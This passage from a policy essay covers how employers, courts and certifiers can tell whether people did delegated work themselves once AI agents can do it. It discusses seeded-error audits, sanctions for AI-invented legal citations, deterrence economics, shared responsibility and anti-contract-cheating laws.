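(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.75, *n* = 60 and *z* = 1.96, this gives a range of about 63% to 84%. The office can tell that she does far better than Anthropic's testers, but not whether she does better than a colleague who caught 41.

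The rate also helps estimate how many real errors she misses. If she found 30 real errors in the same period and catches 75% of them, there were probably about 40, so she missed about ten. With the two ends of the interval as the catch rate, the total could be from 36 to 48. These estimates depend on the real errors being about as hard to find as the seeded ones.

The office must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 60. If a reviewer rejects even a tenth of the sound claims, sick people may wait weeks for money they are owed. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A pharmacist checking chemotherapy doses should accept far more false alarms than an accountant checking taxi receipts.

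Reviewers should know that the office uses seeded errors, but not which files contain them. At first, the office should use the results to improve the work. If everyone misses the same kind of error, the form is probably badly laid out, and if everyone gets worse after 3 p.m., the workload is too high. If the office punishes reviewers for their first bad month, they will learn to reject anything doubtful.

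### When an agent takes the test as well

An agent can pass every one of these checks in the reviewer's place. It can keep a file open for 96 seconds, record a first judgement, and write a reason that mentions the 40 beds. It may also catch more seeded errors than she would, as Anthropic's checker did. If nobody supervises the review, a 75% catch rate is evidence of how well the files were reviewed under her name, but not that she reviewed them herself.

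Whether that matters depends on what the relying party needs. If an insurer only wants to avoid paying the same bill twice, it should choose whatever combination of people and software catches the most errors with the fewest false alarms, and stop recording the result as a person's judgement. If the law or the patient requires a doctor's judgement, the insurer has to supervise some of the reviewing.

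| Step | What an agent could do for the reviewer | What still needs supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting sign-offs and capping the load | Nothing, since the employer does this | Nothing |
| Judging before the machine's answer appears | Supply the "independent" judgement | A sample of first judgements, made without access to AI |
| Giving reasons tied to the case | Write them | A short conversation about a few recent decisions |
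| Re-reviewing a sample | Do the second review too | The second reviewer, at least some of the time |
| Catching seeded errors | Find them | Some batches with seeded errors |

Supervision can be occasional. Twice a year, a reviewer could spend two hours in a meeting room checking a batch of ordinary files, some with seeded errors, on a computer that has only the tools she is allowed to use. A colleague could then ask her about three decisions from the previous week. She may reread those case files first, because nobody remembers every case, but she should be able to explain what she weighed and what would have changed her mind.

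The office can also compare her results in the room with those at her desk. If she catches 57 of 60 seeded errors at her desk but only 36 of 60 similar ones in the room, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. An agent may be helping her at her desk, or she may be nervous in the room or lack a reference book she normally uses, so the office should ask her. If she reads each file and uses an agent to catch what she overlooks, it may be better to permit this, because patients are safer when 95% of errors are caught than when 60% are. But if she can't explain the three decisions either, the insurer has no good evidence that a doctor has been judging its claims.

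## Holding people and companies responsible

Test centres, oral checks and supervised reviews are expensive ways to show that a person did something herself. A certifier could stop requiring that proof and let people delegate whatever they like, as long as they take full responsibility for the result. An insurance reviewer could then hand every claim to an agent, and she or her employer would pay for each wrong decision.

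### The case for delegating freely

Much of commerce already holds people responsible for the result, whoever does the work. A builder who promises a sound wall may have anyone lay the bricks, and the customer hardly cares who did if the builder pays when the wall falls down. This approach requires no webcam monitoring and avoids false accusations from AI detectors. People who are liable for mistakes have good reason to check an agent's work closely where a mistake would be serious, and they usually know the work better than a regulator does. As agents improve, people can check less without waiting for anyone to rewrite the rule. Liability would also give reviewers a reason to use agents that catch errors they would miss.

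*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, examines when this reasoning holds. Liability works well when people know more about the risks of their work than a regulator could. Safety rules that apply in advance work better when people couldn't pay for the harm they cause, or when they are unlikely to be sued because the harm appears late or is hard to trace.

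Many certifying tasks can lead to harm that appears late, is hard to trace, or costs more than the responsible person can pay. Suppose an engineer lets an agent approve a roof design, and the roof begins to sag 15 years later. She may have retired or died, and many US states bar claims against a building's designers after a fixed period, often about ten years. If a nurse has an agent take her drug-calculation test and later gives a child an overdose, the effects may look like the child's illness, and an inquiry may never connect them to the test. Even if it does, few nurses could pay for a lifetime of care.

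Compulsory insurance would help with the last problem, because the family could at least collect. But if an insurer charges everyone the same premium, the signer has less reason to be careful. To charge delegators more, the insurer has to find out who they are, which is the problem the certifier was trying to avoid.

Compensation also comes too late for a ward manager who has to decide which nurse can work alone tonight.

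### Lawyers and invented cases

If liability makes people pay attention anywhere, it should do so with court filings. A named lawyer signs each one and can lose her licence over it, and her opponent has both the skill and the motive to look for mistakes within weeks.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and another had signed the brief without checking it. When the airline couldn't find the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel wrote in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that there is "nothing inherently improper" about getting help from a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role". In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to every judge whom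 ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

England's leading decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited cases that didn't exist. She also wrote that the law "requires" a council to house someone while it reviews a decision about him, when the law says only that it "may" do so. In the second, a man suing a bank did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

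The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, just as they must check a trainee's work. It listed its powers, which run from public criticism to a referral to the police, and added that criticism alone would rarely be enough. But carelessness alone isn't contempt of court, which requires a lawyer to know that the material is false or not honestly believe it to be true. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but didn't start them, partly because she was inexperienced. IBA's *UK judge warns lawyers about risks of AI use in court* reports that she and the law centre that instructed her had already been ordered to pay £2,000 each. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

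Later sanctions have been much heavier. The largest financial penalty on US lawyers came in a woman's $12 million lawsuit against her brothers over an Oregon winery. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* describes three briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The judge found that the woman's main lawyer had tried to cover this up by deleting the fakes and refiling. In December 2025, the judge permanently dismissed her claim.

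Courts have also begun to stop lawyers from practising over AI-generated citations. In June 2026 a US federal appeals court issued six-month suspensions to two immigration lawyers who hadn't checked citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. The Board of Immigration Appeals extended one of those suspensions to the immigration courts, where immigration lawyers do much of their work, in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026). The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years, according to Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*.

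Victims may not collect the money a court orders someone to pay them. On 24 November 2026 Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases and neglected several clients. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she owed more than $647,000, most of it for malpractice unrelated to AI, and had paid none of it by March. She had agreed to pay a $7,500 penalty for the invented cases at $250 a month but hadn't made any payments. A New York lawyer whom a judge ordered to pay almost $39,000 had given his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. If this happens with licensed professionals under a judge's supervision, someone who relied on a warehouse worker's certification can't count on collecting from the worker.

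### What 2,334 cases show about deterrence

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has tracked such cases since April 2025 in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 on 23 November.

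This is a count of court decisions, many of which end in a warning. It also covers people without lawyers, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. In October 2026, the legal-data company Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries for US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

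More lawyers are using AI, but that explains only part of the fifteenfold rise in one year. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But about 30% of American lawyers told the American Bar Association in 2024 that they used AI, so the number of users could at most have roughly tripled.

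Opponents and judges are probably also checking more citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubted this explanation because better detection should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. That doesn't follow, because hardly anyone goes back to check citations in closed cases.

New cases have fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Late reports may erase some of this decline. The database held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, but Robert's figures imply that more than 900 date from before 2026. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, not fear of punishment. The mistakes may also be getting harder to find. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now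 often involves false quotations or misstatements of the law.

So neither the growth up to 2025 nor the recent fall proves whether penalties work, because nobody knows how many lawyers would have filed unchecked briefs if judges had punished no one. The penalties didn't deter everybody. An Alabama lawyer, told that he had cited an invented precedent, promised that it wouldn't happen again and cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", as a judge noted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

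Charlotin's database can contain only briefs in which something went wrong, so it leaves out lawyers who sign an AI-written brief without reading it and are lucky. He doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", which is reasonable given that American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year. But as the tools improve, more of the unread briefs will be correct, and the number of cases can fall while lawyers read less carefully than before. That should please a judge who wants only accurate citations, but not a client who is paying for her lawyer's judgement.

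### The price of skipping a course

The economics of deterrence starts from a simple comparison. If skipping a course saves an employee time worth *g*, and the employer catches a share *p* of those who skip, a penalty *F* makes skipping a losing bet on average only if

*pF* > *g*, or *F* > *g*/*p*.

For a course that takes $100 worth of time, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

| Share of skippers caught | Penalty needed |
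|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 |
| 5% | $2,000 |
| 10% | $1,000 |
| 50% | $200 |

Hardly any employer would fine someone $10,000 for skipping a privacy training module, and a court or union might well stop one that tried. Employees know this, so they wouldn't believe the threat. A $1,000 penalty is still harsh, but an employer could plausibly impose the equivalent by reducing a bonus.

The same calculation suggests that most penalties for lawyers are too small to change behaviour by themselves. Suppose checking a brief takes five hours at $300 an hour, so it costs $1,500. If one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and opponents or judges catch half of those, a lawyer who doesn't check has a 2.5% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $60,000 ($1,500/0.025) to make checking worthwhile. If better tools cut the rate of invented cases to one in 200, it would have to exceed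 $600,000. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Lawyers also fear for their reputations and licences, which is probably why most check.

In this arithmetic, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but people don't seem to respond equally to the two. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much better evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people than that the severity of the punishment does. One reason is that a penalty deters people only if they believe they risk receiving it, and making it harsher doesn't change that belief if nobody around them has ever received it.

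A Danish tax experiment resembles certification more closely than most research on crime does. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax authority to send letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. Some letters said the recipient would certainly be audited, and others said half of the recipients would be. Both letters led people to report more income than those who got no letter, and the certain audit had the larger effect. The audits found almost no cheating on income that employers and banks had reported separately, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. An online course is like the second kind of income, because the only record comes from the employee's own account.

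Making punishment certain doesn't always work, though. In Hawaii, judges gave people on probation a short jail term for every failed drug test, and a randomized trial found large falls in drug use and arrests. When researchers repeated the trial at four sites elsewhere in the United States, arrests did not fall overall. There is also little research on cheating itself. *The Causes and Prevention of Commercial Contract Cheating* (2022), a review of studies from 2012 to 2020, concluded that researchers had "barely" tested the remedies they recommended.

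The evidence still favours spending on checks before raising penalties. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper in which service workers failed to check AI's output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Checks also help the certifier identify unreliable certificates, which a penalty can't do if nobody receives it. Under every method of checking, some honest people will be wrongly accused, and a smaller penalty does them less harm.

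A small penalty that is rarely imposed can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. If an employer fines employees $20 for having an AI agent complete a course, many may consider this a fair price.

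Penalties should also be lighter for people who admit what they did. Vaquill quotes two federal appeals courts that said they would probably have imposed, or might have imposed, lighter sanctions if the lawyers had been open about their mistakes. A nurse who admits she had an AI agent take her test gives the hospital a chance to retest her before she harms anyone, so it makes sense to treat her more leniently than one who lies about it.

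### The moral crumple zone

Heavier penalties can punish the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on a human who had little control over it. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

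One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Operators made the accident worse by reducing the flow of emergency water, and early accounts blamed them, although the plant's designers had given them misleading information.

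A manager who has to approve 400 AI recommendations in a morning can't read them all. She may not be allowed to reject many, and if one turns out badly, her name is in the log. Holding her liable would deter her from taking the job, but it wouldn't help her read faster. Before blaming someone for a sign-off, an investigator should establish whether she had enough time, information and authority to catch the mistake. If she didn't, the employer designed a review that was bound to fail.

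This doesn't excuse a nurse who lets her agent take the drug-calculation test, because she controls the most important fact, which is whether she takes it herself. Nor does it excuse a professional who lends someone her name. In the Oregon case, the main lawyer wasn't licensed in the state, so a local lawyer took part in a mostly procedural role. The local lawyer said he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the false briefs, but the judge still made him pay $14,000. That seems fair if he could have read them, since the court requires a local lawyer so that somebody answerable to it takes part. In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but fined only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for it anyway.

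People can also blame a subordinate instead of a machine. A Colorado lawyer noticed before a hearing that his filing cited invented cases, said nothing, and then falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended in 2023.

### Who should answer for what

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an AI agent completes a certification for a person, that is often more than one party, because each controls something the others don't.

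| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Whether she delegates | Delegating what she had to do herself, and false statements about it |
| The employer | Workload, tools, training and supervision | Harm from careless work, and reviews that nobody had time to do |
| The certifier | The task, its rules and its security | Certificates that it knows agents can earn, if it doesn't warn those who rely on them |
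| The agent maker | The agent's defaults, refusals and labels, and its advertising | Ignoring clear bans, making false declarations, and selling agents for cheating |

Employers can monitor their employees and can usually pay more than they can, which was also the argument in *Pavelic* for making law firms share a lawyer's penalty. The English court in *Ayinde* went further and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers that, in future cases, it would ask whether they had taken practical steps to prevent misuse. Local Government Lawyer reports that the court considered guidance alone insufficient.

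An employer that has an AI policy and trains its staff may deserve some credit. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who was told that the quotations in his brief didn't exist, then removed the quotation marks and left the false claims in place. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so in November 2026 the court spared the firm and made him pay $2,500. But he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, which suggests how little a policy can guarantee. It would be better to spare a careful employer punishment but still make it compensate anyone harmed. Otherwise employers will buy training mainly to shift the losses onto their staff.

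Certifiers are the easiest to overlook because they usually do the investigating. A training company misleads its customers if it has watched an agent finish its course and still sells the certificate as proof that employees know the material. It should at least publish what it has tested and state what the certificate no longer shows.

### What agent makers can say for themselves

The makers' best argument is that users decide what the agent does. A browser agent fills in forms, and the same clicks can renew a parking permit or complete an exam. The maker often can't tell a graded quiz from a practice quiz, or a cheat from a student with a disability whose college has approved the agent. An agent that refused everything that looked like coursework would block a lot of honest studying. We don't hold a phone company responsible when someone dictates exam answers over the phone. And if makers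 had to pay for every misuse, they would have to monitor users far more closely than most people would like.

This is a good argument against holding makers responsible for every delegated quiz. It is much weaker when the page includes a notice that a person must do the task. Claude stopped completing Xu and Malkin's survey once the page included a request for human answers, so an agent can recognize and obey such a notice. A maker can also have its agent stop at a declaration such as "I completed this course myself" and hand it back to the user. These measures don't require judging the user's motives, and declining to take them is the maker's own choice.

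### Laws against selling cheating

Several countries, including Ireland, Australia and England, have made it a crime to sell contract cheating services, and their laws may apply to some AI agents. Ireland's 2019 law forbids doing an assignment or taking an exam in a student's place, as well as advertising such services, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €100,000 fine. Australia's 2020 law carries up to two years in prison for commercial providers. England's 2022 Act also covers advertising, but the only penalty is a fine.

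Australia has done the most to enforce its law. In 2021 its regulator, TEQSA, won a court order blocking a cheating website, and internet companies have since blocked several hundred more. In 2025 TEQSA began its first case for financial penalties, against the American homework-help company Chegg, whose human experts answered students' questions. Ireland and England appear to have had no widely reported convictions. Many essay mills operate from abroad, so police and regulators can do little except block their sites and advertisements.

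None of these laws mentions AI, but some of their wording is broad. The English offence covers commercial services that do some or all of a student's assignment for her, if nobody could reasonably think she had done the work herself. An agent that logs in to Canvas and finishes a quiz does this. The Australian law covers doing, as well as supplying, work that could reasonably be regarded as a substantial part of an assessment the student must do herself.

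A company that sells an agent to do coursework would find it hard to defend itself. The maker of Einstein, one such agent, withdrew it within days. Like an essay mill, the company knew who its customers were and what they wanted. It couldn't easily argue that software did the work, since the company provided the service.

Makers of general-purpose agents are harder to prosecute under these laws, which legislatures wrote with essay mills in mind. Such a maker sells a subscription to everyone, doesn't know which assignments its agent completes, and may forbid cheating in its terms. Courts also usually read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. A prosecutor would have a better chance if the maker had advertised to students that the agent could do their homework. OpenAI's slogan "Here to help you through finals" probably isn't enough, because a tutor could use it too. If legislatures want to cover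 general-purpose agents, they should write a specific duty, such as obeying a clear notice on the page, rather than rely on courts to extend a law against ghostwriters.

The Irish, Australian and English laws protect education, so they don't cover an agent that completes an employer's anti-bribery course. But employers often buy the agents their staff use, so unlike colleges, they can refuse to buy an agent unless its maker agrees that it will stop at every course and sign-off the employer has marked as personal.
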